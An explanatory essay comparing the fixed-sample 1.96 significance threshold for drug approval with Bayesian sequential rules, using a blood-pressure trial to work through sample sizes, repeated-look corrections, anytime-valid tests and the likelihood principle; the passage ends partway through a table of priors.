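# Approving a treatment: the fixed-sample 1.96 threshold compared with Bayesian sequential rules

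## How a fixed-sample trial leads to approval at 1.96

In most countries a company may sell a new drug only after a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has approved it. The main evidence is usually a randomised trial, in which patients are assigned by chance to receive either the new treatment or a control, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. Trial results are noisy, so the regulator needs a rule for deciding whether to approve the drug. Under the standard rule, the sponsor (the company that designs and pays for the trial) fixes the number of patients beforehand, and the drug passes if a number called the z-statistic exceeds 1.96. Under a Bayesian sequential rule, sponsor and regulator start from a probability distribution for how well the treatment works, update it as results arrive, and use those results to decide when to end the trial. The decades-old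 dispute between the two approaches has recently become more practical. In January 2026, the FDA announced draft guidance meant to encourage the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical trials (Adusumilli and Vemulapati, *Designing persuasive experiments*, 2026).

### The decision and the test

Suppose a company has developed a drug for high blood pressure. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) use this case to compare the two approaches in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*. The outcome is the fall in a patient's blood pressure, which has a standard deviation σ of 15 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) across patients. The smallest clinically important difference between the drug and standard care is 5 mmHg.

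The drug's effect, μ, is its true average benefit over the control. Future patients gain from approval if μ is positive and lose if it is negative. Nobody observes μ, so the regulator must approve or reject the drug based only on d, the observed difference between the two groups' averages.

With n patients in each group (or "arm") of the trial, d has a standard error of σ√(2/n). This is the typical distance between d and μ due to chance in which patients enrol and how they respond. With 190 patients per arm, the standard error is 15 × √(2/190), or about 1.54 mmHg. The z-statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error, so a difference of 4 mmHg in a trial of this size gives z = 2.6.

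If the drug has no effect, z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 95% of that curve lies between −1.96 and 1.96, with 2.5% beyond each end. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, results beyond either end are significant. Regulators approve a drug only if it is significantly better than the control, so a drug with no effect is approved 2.5% of the time, which is the type I error rate. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the sponsor designs the trial and the regulator applies a test fixed before it begins, at a one-sided level of 0.025. A harmful drug is even less likely to be approved. For example, one that raises blood pressure by 1 mmHg relative to the control would be approved in about 1 in 220 trials with 190 patients per arm.

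The 5% figure comes from a general statistical convention, not from a calculation about drugs. In his 1925 textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Ronald Fisher called 1.96, "or nearly 2", standard deviations a convenient limit for judging a deviation significant. *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* credits Fisher with the first formal statement of the criterion, but traces the move toward conventional levels back to the turn of the century. Statisticians then worked in "probable errors", a unit of about 0.67 standard deviations, and Fisher restated their conventions in standard deviations.

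Drug regulation adopted the 5% convention. In 1998 ICH, an international harmonisation body, recommended its guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* to the regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States. The text that the FDA issued gives 5% or less as the conventional type I error rate, and 10% to 20% as the conventional chance of missing a real effect of the target size. The guideline allows the type I error rate to depend on how plausible the effect was beforehand and on the desired impact of the results, and it accepts that other values may be preferable in some cases. Even so, Adusumilli and Vemulapati describe the use of 5% across clinical trials, whatever the stakes, as standard practice.

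### Choosing the number of patients

The type I error rate is the probability of approving a drug that does not work, and power is the probability of approving one whose true effect has a stated positive size, δ. Fixing both gives the usual sample-size formula.

The simplest case is a single group of n patients whose average outcome estimates μ, with σ known. The average has a standard error of σ/√n, so the regulator approves if it exceeds z_α × σ/√n, where z_α is 1.96. Now suppose the true effect is δ. Subtract δ from the average and from the cutoff, and divide both by the standard error. The probability of approval is then the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

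z_α − δ√n/σ.

The sponsor wants that probability to be, say, 90%. A standard normal variable exceeds −1.28 with probability 90%, so write z_β = 1.28 and set the expression above equal to −z_β. Solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² (σ/δ)².

A trial with two arms compares two averages, each with its own noise, so the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n instead of σ²/n. The number needed in each arm doubles:

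n per arm = 2 (z_α + z_β)² (σ/δ)².

For the blood-pressure drug, this is 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (15/5)², or about 189. Sokolova and colleagues round it to 190 patients per arm, 380 in total.

The formula assumes arms of equal size, which give the most precise estimate for a given total number of patients when outcomes are equally variable in both arms. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, give the general version. If a share π of N patients receives the treatment, the squared standard error is σ²/(π(1−π)N). Putting two thirds of the patients on the new drug therefore requires 12.5% more patients than an equal split for the same precision.

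The required sample size depends mainly on the ratio σ/δ, because the ratio is squared in the formula. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an example of a trial with the same power that needs only 84 patients per arm to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. The blood-pressure trial has a target of a third of a standard deviation and needs 190 per arm. Halving that target to 2.5 mmHg would raise the requirement to about 757 per arm.

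The size of the trial therefore depends on who picks δ and how. The FDA's guideline allows δ to be either the smallest clinically relevant effect or the effect the sponsor anticipates, if that is larger. A sponsor who anticipates 10 mmHg could run the trial with 48 patients per arm. If the true effect were 5 mmHg, which would still matter to patients, the drug would have a 37% chance of approval. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, quote medical writers who call undersized trials "scientifically useless", and hence unethical, and others who consider oversized trials unethical because they involve more people than necessary.

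### The cutoff falls as the fixed size grows

The threshold on the z-statistic stays at 1.96 whatever the size of the trial. The threshold on the observed difference does not. For a single average it is 1.96σ/√n, and for two equal arms it is 1.96σ√(2/n). Adusumilli and Vemulapati write it as 1.96σ/√t, where t measures the total number of observations and σ is the sum of the two arms' standard deviations, which absorbs the extra factor. For the blood-pressure drug it works out like this:

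| Patients per arm | Standard error (mmHg) | Smallest observed difference that wins approval (mmHg) | Power if the true effect is 5 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.00 | 5.9 | 38% |
| 100 | 2.12 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 190 | 1.54 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 400 | 1.06 | 2.1 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.3 | over 99% |

With 50 patients per arm, an observed difference of 5 mmHg, the effect doctors hoped for, is too small for the drug to pass, while 1.5 mmHg is enough with 1,000 per arm, even though clinicians said at the outset that anything under 5 would not matter much. The rule is working as intended in both cases, because the cutoff marks how large a difference chance could plausibly produce in a trial of that size, and chance produces smaller differences in larger trials. In a trial sized for 90% power to detect δ, the cutoff is always about 60% of δ, since 1.96/(1.96 + 1.28) is roughly 0.6.

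Each row describes a separate trial whose size the sponsor chose before it began. The 2.5% holds for each row taken alone. It does not hold for one trial that grows from 50 patients per arm to 1,000, with approval as soon as the running difference clears the cutoff in the third column.

### Starting from a prior

A sponsor planning the large final trial (phase 3) normally has results from a smaller, earlier one (phase 2). Sokolova and colleagues suppose that phase 2 suggested an effect of about 10 mmHg, and they express the remaining uncertainty as a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. This is a prior, the probability distribution for μ before the new trial's data. Under this prior, there is about a 2% chance that the drug is worse than the control and a 16% chance that the effect is under 5 mmHg.

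Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data into a posterior, the distribution for μ once the data are in. When both prior and data are normal, the arithmetic is short. Let m₀ be the prior mean, v the prior variance, and s the standard error of the observed difference d. The posterior is again normal, and its mean is

m = (m₀/v + d/s²) / (1/v + 1/s²).

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed difference, each weighted by its precision (one over its variance). The precisions add, so the posterior variance is 1/(1/v + 1/s²), which is smaller than both v and s².

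In the blood-pressure example v is 25 and s² is 450/n, and these two are equal when n is 18. The prior therefore counts for as much as 18 patients per arm who showed an average benefit of 10 mmHg, and the formula reduces to

m = (18 × 10 + n × d) / (18 + n).

Suppose the observed difference is 2 mmHg. After 20 patients per arm, the posterior mean is 5.8 mmHg because the prior still has almost half the weight. After 190 per arm, the prior's weight has fallen to 9%, and the posterior mean is 2.7 mmHg with a standard deviation of about 1.5 mmHg.

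If benefits and harms count in proportion to their size, the regulator should approve the treatment when the posterior mean is zero or more and reject it otherwise. Adusumilli and Vemulapati adopt this rule. It and the 1.96 rule can easily lead to different decisions. For example, a difference of 2 mmHg with 190 patients per arm gives z = 1.3 and a posterior mean of 2.7, so the regulator would reject the treatment under the 1.96 rule but approve it under the posterior-mean rule.

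The same example also shows why people worry about priors. With 190 patients per arm, the posterior mean is positive whenever the observed difference is above −0.9 mmHg, so a regulator who accepted this prior would approve a drug that had done slightly worse than the control in the trial. This cannot happen with a prior mean of zero, because the posterior mean then always has the same sign as the observed difference. Manski and Tetenov find the Bayesian approach compelling for anyone with a credible prior, but they add that Bayesian statisticians have long struggled to say where such a prior should come from.

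### Exogenous and endogenous sample size

So far the Bayesian calculation has used a trial of fixed size. Under a sequential rule, whoever runs the trial computes the posterior mean and variance after each result or batch of results, then decides whether to stop or continue. Once the trial stops, the regulator approves if m is at least zero and rejects otherwise.

Suppose that in the example, after 20 patients per arm, the observed difference is 6.2 mmHg. The posterior mean is then 8, with a standard deviation of 3.4, and the chance that the drug is worse than the control is about 1%. It makes sense to stop here because further patients would cost money and probably not change the decision. If the early results had been bad enough to pull the posterior mean down near zero, the case for continuing would be much stronger, because the decision would be very close and the next batch could well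 reverse it.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano make a related point without using a prior. An ordinary test has two outcomes, but the person who reads the results can adopt the policy, reject it, or collect more evidence. A result below 1.96 may mean that the drug is useless or only that the trial was small. The fixed rule keeps the drug off the market in both cases.

In the standard trial the sample size is what economists call exogenous, meaning that something outside the process fixes it. The sponsor writes 380 into the protocol, and that number stays the same however well or badly the drug seems to work. Under the sequential rule the sample size is endogenous, meaning that the process determines it. Two trials of the same drug, run to the same plan, could end at 60 patients and at 500 purely because different patients happened to enrol early.

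A sponsor can use a prior to plan a trial of fixed size. Sokolova and colleagues correctly say that such a design needs fewer patients for comparable power averaged over the prior. In their example, though, the reduction is modest if the regulator keeps the 1.96 test. Reaching an average power of 90% takes about 164 patients per arm instead of 190. The prior still allows for small effects, which a trial of that size often misses.

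A 2005 result by Inoue and colleagues suggests that frequentists and Bayesians are closer on choosing a sample size than their quarrel implies. For a single average with σ = 1, a target δ of 0.1, 90% power and a one-sided 5% test, the standard frequentist formula gives 857 observations. A Bayesian who thinks that effects of zero and δ are equally likely, and who wants a 92.8% chance of picking the right one, also needs 857. The two sample sizes match for any choice of δ. This agreement depends on a convenient set-up (normal data, known variance, two candidate effects), though Inoue and colleagues extend it to some others.

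A trial can have an endogenous sample size, one that depends on its own data, without using a prior. Group-sequential trials, in which statisticians analyse the data at a few planned looks and may stop early, are common. According to the guideline the FDA issued, their exact size "cannot be fixed in advance" because it depends partly on chance. The guideline also says that most trials intended to show efficacy should run to their full planned size, stopping early only for ethical reasons or because the power is no longer acceptable.

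The distinction matters because the 2.5% figure is the probability that chance alone would push z above 1.96 at a fixed n. If the results influence n, z no longer follows the standard normal distribution when the trial stops. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, testing at the usual threshold at ten successive looks raised the false positive rate from 5% to 19%.

### What the 1.96 rule guarantees

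Suppose the sponsor fixes the sample size, the regulator tests one prespecified outcome once, and the trial is large enough for the normal approximation to hold. Then a treatment with zero effect wins approval with probability 2.5%, and a harmful one with a smaller probability. This holds for any σ, any sample size, and any prior beliefs about the drug. A treatment whose effect equals δ wins approval with the probability the sponsor planned for, provided the sponsor got σ right.

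Both statements give the chance of approval for a drug with a given effect. The chance that an approved drug is useless also depends on the share of useless drugs among those entering trials. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate drugs lower blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than the control and the other 800 do nothing. With 190 patients per arm, regulators approve about 180 of the good drugs and 20 of the useless ones, so one approved drug in ten does not work. If only 50 of the 1,000 are good, regulators approve about 45 good drugs and 24 useless ones, so about a third of approved drugs do not work, even though the type I error rate is still 2.5%.

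The size of the benefit enters the rule only through z. A trial with 10,000 patients per arm can reach z = 2 with an observed difference of 0.42 mmHg, and the drug passes. A trial with 50 per arm that finds 5.7 mmHg has z = 1.9, and the drug fails. The second estimate is far less certain, which is a reason for caution, but a regulator who wanted to lower blood pressure as much as possible might not choose the first drug over the second. Epanomeritakis and Viviano calculate the highest cost at which a follow-up study would still be worth running. They show that for two trials with the same p-value, this cost is higher for the less precise one, because it leaves larger effects in doubt.

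Neither the threshold nor the sample-size formula includes the number of future patients or the cost of an observation. If σ and δ are the same, the trial needs the same 380 people whether the disease affects two thousand people or twenty million. A sponsor will certainly consider the cost of an observation when choosing δ, however.

A trial designer can account for welfare without using a prior. Manski and Tetenov propose making the trial large enough that the expected welfare from the resulting decision is within a small amount ε of the best treatment's, whatever the true effects are. They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference that matters clinically. Regulators have tended to consider welfare case by case. Adusumilli and Vemulapati point to the approvals of Makena, Exondys 51 and Aduhelm, where the evidence of benefit was limited when judged by the 5% standard and the FDA emphasised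 urgent demand for new therapies.

They also offer what may be the best explanation for why a uniform threshold has survived. A regulator can apply the 1.96 rule without knowing the sponsor's costs or expected profits, which it usually cannot verify and which the sponsor has a strong incentive to misstate.

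## What happens to the 1.96 rule when the data decide the sample size

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reports a survey of 40 cancer trials. Investigators had set the number of patients beforehand in 34 of them, but in 33 they analysed results while the trial was still running, typically every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Six tested for significance repeatedly and ended the trial once a test came out significant, a method for which the 2.5% guarantee no longer holds.

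### Testing at 1.96 after every batch

Suppose a drug has no effect, and the sponsor tests it after every batch of patients and claims success as soon as z exceeds 1.96. Each look gives chance another opportunity to push z over the threshold. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the consequences in 1969. Pocock gives these rates for two-sided tests at equally spaced looks:

| Number of looks | Chance of a significant difference when there is none |
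|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

These figures count differences in either direction, so for a modest number of looks the false approval rate is about half as high. Ten looks raise it from 2.5% to roughly 10%. *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (2020) reports about the same rate in simulations of repeated one-sided tests. Regulators would then approve nearly 80 of the 800 useless drugs in the earlier example, instead of 20.

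Ten looks at accumulating data give a false positive 19% of the time, rather than the 40% expected from ten independent tests, because successive looks share most of their data. The correlation between z at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the smaller sample size to the larger, so it is 0.71 between looks at 100 and 200 patients. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), from a University of Washington course, gives the example of one look after 10 observations and another after 10,000. These looks share so little data that their results are almost independent, and the false positive rate is close to the 9.75% for two independent tests, compared with 8.3% for two equally spaced looks.

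This also explains the last row of the table. Each time the sample grows a hundredfold, z is almost a fresh draw from the bell curve, with a 2.5% chance of landing above 1.96. A trial with no limit gets infinitely many such draws, so z eventually exceeds 1.96. The same is true of any fixed threshold. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the peaks of z grow like √(2 log log n), which increases without bound but extremely slowly, from about 2.1 at 10,000 observations to 2.5 at a billion. No real trial gets near the 100% limit, and the increase in false positives that matters in practice happens in the first ten or twenty looks.

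### Raising the threshold

The simplest correction is to use one higher threshold at every look. Pocock's method fixes the number of looks in advance and sets the threshold for z so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of exceeding it at one or more looks. The threshold is 2.18 for two looks, 2.41 for five and 2.56 for ten.

Pocock illustrates the effect of repeated looks at the data with a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, analysed as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the last one, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives z = 2.06. That would be significant in a single test, but it is below the higher threshold required with five looks. Pocock describes the apparent advantage as interesting but inconclusive.

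Many clinicians find it hard to accept that a trial can end with z above 1.96 and still fail. The O'Brien-Fleming method mostly avoids this by making early stopping very difficult. Its threshold at look i is a constant divided by √i, so with ten looks the thresholds are 6.60, 4.67, 3.81, 3.30, 2.95, 2.69, 2.49, 2.33, 2.20 and 2.09. An older proposal, Haybittle-Peto, uses 3 at every interim look and 1.96 at the end. Oddly, a drug could then miss at an interim look with 2.9, do worse among the next patients, and pass at the end with 2.0. This cannot happen under O'Brien-Fleming because its thresholds amount to a fixed bar for the running total of benefit, so a drug below the bar can pass only if later patients add to the total. According to SISCER, Pocock now recommends against the method he proposed.

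Both methods raise the largest number of patients a trial might need, but they lower the average number if the drug works. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the ratios for three looks at 90% power. Applied to the blood-pressure trial, with its target effect of 5 mmHg, they come to about:

| Design | Thresholds for z | Maximum patients | Average if the effect is 5 mmHg | Average if the effect is zero |
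|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 1.96 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Pocock, three looks | 2.29 at each | 437 | 274 | 433 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, three looks | 3.47, 2.45, 2.00 | 386 | 304 | 385 |

The O'Brien-Fleming design raises the maximum sample size by only six patients and lowers the average by 76 when the drug works. Neither design lowers the average when the drug is useless, because these versions stop early only for success.

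Trials rarely keep to a neat schedule of looks. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed choosing a function that sets how much of the 2.5% false approval rate the trial may have used by each point, then calculating each threshold when the look takes place. SISCER gives the example of a survival trial planned to end after 200 deaths, with looks at 58, 110 and 200. One common function allows a cumulative false approval rate of 0.003% by the first look, 0.25% by the second and 2.5% by the end, which gives thresholds of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97.

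These corrections took decades to become routine. McPherson published a two-page explanation for doctors in 1974, with a table of corrected significance levels. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, attribute the delay to slow computing and a long debate over which correction was best. They date general agreement on conservative thresholds for early analyses to the late 1990s or early 2000s.

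### Tests that remain valid whenever the trial stops

Group-sequential methods still require planning a finite number of looks at the data and an intended final sample size. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares them with anytime-valid tests, which keep the type I error rate at its target even if someone checks the data continuously and stops whenever they like. Much of the recent work on these tests comes from software companies, where staff watch experiments on web pages in real time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) discusses how watching an ordinary test this way inflates its error rates.

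The usual construction starts with a probability distribution over possible effects. After each result, it divides the average probability of the data so far under that distribution by their probability if the drug has no effect. This ratio starts at 1, and if the drug has no effect, its expected value stays at 1 however many patients enrol, like the wealth of a gambler who plays at fair odds. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever holding 40 units. So if the regulator approves only when the ratio reaches 40, a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of approval, whenever the trial stops.

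For the blood-pressure drug, suppose the possible effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. The ratio then reaches 40 when z is about 3.3 in a trial with 200 to 1,000 patients in total, and when z is 3.6 in a trial with 10,000. The threshold has to keep rising as patients are added because the peaks of z also keep rising.

With a threshold that high, an experiment must be allowed to grow larger to keep its power. Schultzberg (2026), in *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping*, calculates how much larger. At the 2.5% level and 90% power, the three methods compared need between 1.8 and 2.1 times the fixed sample size. The lowest figure would raise the maximum for the blood-pressure trial from 380 patients to about 680. With a 5% level, 80% power and monitoring from early on, the factor is two to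 three. These are maximums, and an experiment on an effective treatment will usually stop well short of them. Schultzberg works at Spotify, where another thousand observations cost very little. For a drug trial with two or three scheduled looks, O'Brien-Fleming gives the same guarantee with far fewer extra patients.

### Why the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule

All of these repairs make the significance of a set of results depend on what the investigators planned to do. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, use an example from the statistician Donald Berry. Two investigators, A and B, report the same 200 outcomes, with z = 1.75. B had planned to stop at 200 and, at a one-sided 5% level, needs z above 1.645, so B can claim a significant result. A had planned to enrol another 200 patients if the first 200 did not produce a significant result.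 Under Pocock's method, A needs z above 1.88 and so cannot yet claim significance.

A Bayesian would give A and B the same answer. To see why, write s_k for the probability that the trial stops after k results, given what those results were. For most plans s_k is either 0 or 1. The probability density of seeing results y₁ to y_n and then stopping is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_{n−1}) s_n × f(y₁|μ) f(y₂|μ) … f(y_n|μ),

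where f(y|μ) is the density of a single outcome when the true effect is μ. Read as a function of μ, with the data held fixed, this expression is the likelihood. The stopping terms depend on the results but not on μ. To compare an effect of 5 mmHg with an effect of zero, divide one likelihood by the other. The stopping terms are the same in both, so they cancel.

In the blood-pressure trial, with n patients per arm and an observed difference of d, the ratio that remains is

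exp[(5d − 12.5) × n/450].

With 100 patients per arm and an observed difference of 4 mmHg, the data are 5.3 times as probable under an effect of 5 mmHg as under no effect. This ratio is the same whether the sponsor planned on 100 per arm or stopped there because the results looked good.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the average likelihood over the prior. The stopping terms appear in both the likelihood and its average, so they cancel, and the posterior mean is the same under any stopping rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the general idea to work by George Barnard in the late 1940s.

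The one condition is that the true effect must influence the stopping time only through the trial's own data. Zhou and Ji point out that this fails if investigators schedule an analysis because an outside trial has found a benefit, since the timing is then itself a sign that the drug works.

### The likelihood principle

Frequentists accept this algebra but dispute that the likelihood contains all the evidence a trial provides. According to the likelihood principle, it does, so two results with proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence about μ, even if they come from different experiments.

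*The Bayesian Way* (2025) illustrates the principle with two ways of counting successes. Suppose 9 of 12 patients improve on a drug, and half would improve without it. If the plan was to treat 12 patients, the chance of doing at least this well by luck is 7.3%. If the plan was to continue until three patients had failed to improve, the chance is 3.3%. Only the second result would count as significant at the 5% level. Yet if θ is the true rate of improvement, the likelihood under both plans is θ⁹(1 − θ)³ multiplied by a constant that does not depend on θ (220 for the 12-patient plan and 55 for the three-failures plan).

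In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the principle from two premises that many frequentists also accept. With one further step, it yields the claim about stopping rules:

1. Sufficiency: if a summary of the data keeps everything that bears on θ, two results with the same summary are equally good evidence. For instance, the order in which patients happened to improve does not matter in a 12-patient trial.
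2. Conditionality: if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is whatever the experiment actually run provides. The one that might have been run is irrelevant.
3. Together these imply the likelihood principle.
4. The stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not involve θ, so it makes no difference to the evidence.

The argument for step 3 supposes that a coin toss chose between the 12-patient plan and the three-failures plan, and that either plan would have ended with 9 improvements and 3 failures. The two outcomes have proportional likelihoods in this combined experiment, so a summary that records only "9 and 3" loses no information about θ. The outcomes are therefore equally good evidence by the sufficiency principle. The conditionality principle lets us ignore the coin toss in each case, so the 12-patient result and the three-failures result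 must also be equally good evidence on their own.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo rejects Birnbaum's proof. In a discussion under Mayo (2013), *Who is allowed to cheat?*, she argues that conditioning on the experiment actually run means using that experiment's sampling distribution, so it cannot be a reason to discard sampling distributions. Other frequentists object to what the likelihood principle implies. David Cox, for example, thought that sampling until z reaches 1.96 was enough by itself to refute the principle. Zhou and Ji cite work on both sides of the argument over the proof without trying to settle it.

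Even early advocates of the idea that the stopping rule should not affect inference changed their minds about it. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Leonard Savage, who heard the idea from Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalous that a professional could propose something so obviously wrong. A decade later Savage could scarcely believe that anyone resisted "an idea so patently right", but by then Barnard had abandoned it.

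One popular argument for ignoring stopping rules is that a plan exists only in the experimenter's head, and private intentions cannot change what the data show. Mayo replies that an experimenter who keeps trying until a test succeeds has followed a different procedure, with a different chance of error, and that this difference is not private. That seems right to me, but it does not settle the matter, because a Bayesian can agree that the procedures differ and still deny that the difference tells anyone more about this particular drug.

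### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The most serious objection is that an unscrupulous experimenter could exploit a Bayesian who ignores stopping rules. *Optional stopping in data collection* (2013) credits Francis Anscombe with naming this "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion" in 1954. If a Bayesian starts from a flat prior, which treats every possible effect as equally plausible, the posterior probability that the drug works exceeds 97.5% exactly when z exceeds 1.96. A sponsor who keeps collecting data until z exceeds 1.96 will eventually succeed, even with a useless drug. Armitage warned Savage about this in 1959: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

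Bayesians reply that the sponsor cannot count on success if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1. A flat prior is not proper, because it spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range. Berry points out that the expected value of the posterior probability after the next patient is the same as its current value, so if it is 94% now, nobody can guarantee that it will reach 95%.

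Zhou and Ji prove a stronger result. Suppose trials stop for success when the posterior probability that the drug works exceeds 97.5%, and the prior matches the real distribution of effects across drugs. Each successful trial then stops with less than a 2.5% chance that its drug is useless or harmful, so on average fewer than 2.5% of successful trials are of bad drugs, however often the sponsors looked at the data. If good and bad drugs are equally common to begin with, at most 2.6% of the bad ones succeed.

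This bound and the high type I error rates in another of their calculations are both correct, because they describe different sets of drugs. With a 95% posterior threshold and a prior centred on zero whose standard deviation equals that of the outcome, a drug with no effect succeeds 17% of the time with ten looks and 39% with 1,000. Those rates apply to a drug whose effect is exactly zero, and under this prior effects very close to zero are rare. The bound covers the whole range of bad drugs, most of which are harmful enough that the data quickly show it.

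Anyone who thinks that many drugs do nothing should give an effect of exactly zero its own prior probability. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, showed that a result can then be significant at the 5% level while the posterior probability of no effect is 95%. Suppose the prior for the blood-pressure drug gives zero a probability of one half and spreads the other half normally around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. A z-statistic of 1.96 then leaves a 37% probability of no effect with 190 patients per arm, 53% with 1,000 and about 95% with 300,000. The sponsor who samples until z reaches 1.96 may need so many patients that the result favours no effect. The 1 in 40 limit from the anytime-valid test applies here too, because that test uses the same ratio of probabilities.

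### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee holds only on average, over drugs whose effects follow the prior. Zhou and Ji simulated what happens when they do not. In one set of 10,000 trials, true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1, in units of the outcome's standard deviation, which would be 1.5 mmHg for blood pressure. The statistician stopped for success at a posterior probability of 95%, so no more than about 5% of successes should have been false:

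| Looks | False successes with the correct prior (standard deviation 0.1) | With a prior ten times too wide | With a prior a hundred times too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 19.9% | 22.5% |

In these simulations, even an unrealistically wide prior does little harm with ten or fewer looks at the data, but under continuous monitoring the error rate can reach four times its supposed limit. Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian, concedes a related point in a comment on Mayo's post. He says stopping rules matter to Bayesian inference because they affect how sensitive it is to wrong assumptions.

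All of these priors were centred on zero, which favours the Bayesian rule more than an optimistic prior would. The blood-pressure prior based on phase 2 already puts the probability that the drug works at 97.7%, so a sponsor could meet a 97.5% threshold without enrolling any patients. That is reasonable if the prior is right, but the bound offers no protection if the phase 2 trial was a fluke.

Whether a Bayesian design needs adjusting for repeated looks depends on its goal. Zhou and Ji distinguish three positions. Subjective Bayesians make no adjustment, because the prior and the losses from each mistake already determine what to do. Calibrated Bayesians check the error rates across a range of plausible distributions of effects, and adjust if those rates are too high. Frequentist-oriented designers adjust until the type I error rate meets its target when the true effect is zero. Regulators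 generally insist on this third approach for large confirmatory trials. The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial used a Bayesian design with four planned interim analyses, and its designers set the thresholds to keep the overall type I error rate at 2.5%.

The adjustment can make a Bayesian design almost identical to a frequentist one. In an example with five looks and a one-sided 5% level, Zhou and Ji raise the required posterior probability from 95% to 98.3%. The resulting z thresholds are 2.12 or 2.13, compared with 2.12 under Pocock's method. They could have kept 95% and used a much more sceptical prior, with a standard deviation of 0.054. For blood pressure, this means being 95% sure before the trial that the effect is within 1.6 mmHg of zero. They advise against this because a prior chosen to suit the schedule of looks changes the estimate of the drug's effect as well as the decision.

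### The same evidence can justify different decisions

The stopping rule does not change the posterior once the data are in, but it affects how much a trial is worth before it begins. This is because it determines how many patients the trial is likely to need and how often it will lead to the right decision. A plan to continue until z exceeds 1.96 is very bad by this standard, because the expected number of patients is infinite if the drug is useless.

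Future looks also affect what to do in the middle of a trial. Zhou and Ji describe two more investigators, C and D, who have the same prior and the same 200 outcomes, with z = 1.75. Both can enrol at most 400 patients. C plans another look at 300, while D plans none before the end. The loss is 1 unit for each patient enrolled, 400 for missing a good drug, and 7,600 for approving a bad one. Both investigators put the probability that the drug is bad at 4%, so stopping now and declaring success has an expected loss of about 307 units for both.

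Continuing is cheaper for C than for D because C can pay for 100 more patients and then reconsider, whereas D must pay for all 200. C's best decision is therefore to continue, and D's is to stop. They agree completely about the drug, and neither has violated the likelihood principle, which concerns evidence and not what to do about it.

Stopping rules can also matter to a Bayesian when one party runs the trial and another acts on the result. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) considers decision-makers whose policies influence how others design experiments. A regulator who approves every drug with a high enough posterior probability gives sponsors a reason to choose the stopping rule most likely to reach that probability. The regulator may do better by committing to a policy that takes the stopping rule into account,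 even though the rule doesn't affect what can be inferred about the drug from the finished trial.

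## Choosing the prior, the value of approval and the cost of an observation

Investigators C and D could work out when to stop because each had a prior, a loss for every patient enrolled and a loss for every kind of mistake. A sponsor planning a real trial has to choose these inputs. The prior determines how far early results move the posterior mean. The value of a correct decision and the cost of an observation determine how long the trial is worth continuing. Only their ratio matters, because doubling both leaves every decision unchanged.

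### Phase 2 results and expert opinion

According to Adusumilli and Vemulapati, the FDA's 2026 draft guidance allows sponsors to estimate a prior from phase 2 results or from earlier trials of other treatments. Phase 2 results concern the drug itself, but they tend to overstate its effect, because sponsors take a drug into phase 3 when phase 2 went well, and some of those drugs did well by chance. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (van Zwet and Gelman, 2020) discusses this problem, known as the winner's curse. Estimates that pass a threshold exaggerate the true effects on average, most of all when the true effect is small compared with the standard error.

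The blood-pressure prior used so far, with mean 10 mmHg and standard deviation 5, uses the phase 2 result without adjustment. One way to correct this is to start with the distribution of effects among similar drugs and update it on the phase 2 result. Suppose that distribution is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 5.4 mmHg, as Adusumilli and Vemulapati's calibration implies for this outcome. The table applies three priors to the trial described earlier, in which the drug led by 6.2 mmHg after 20 patients per arm.

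| Prior | Mean and standard deviation (mmHg) | Chance the drug is worse than the control, before the trial | Posterior mean after 20 per arm (mmHg) | Chance the drug is worse, after 20 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 alone | 10 and 5 | 2% | 8.0 | 1% |
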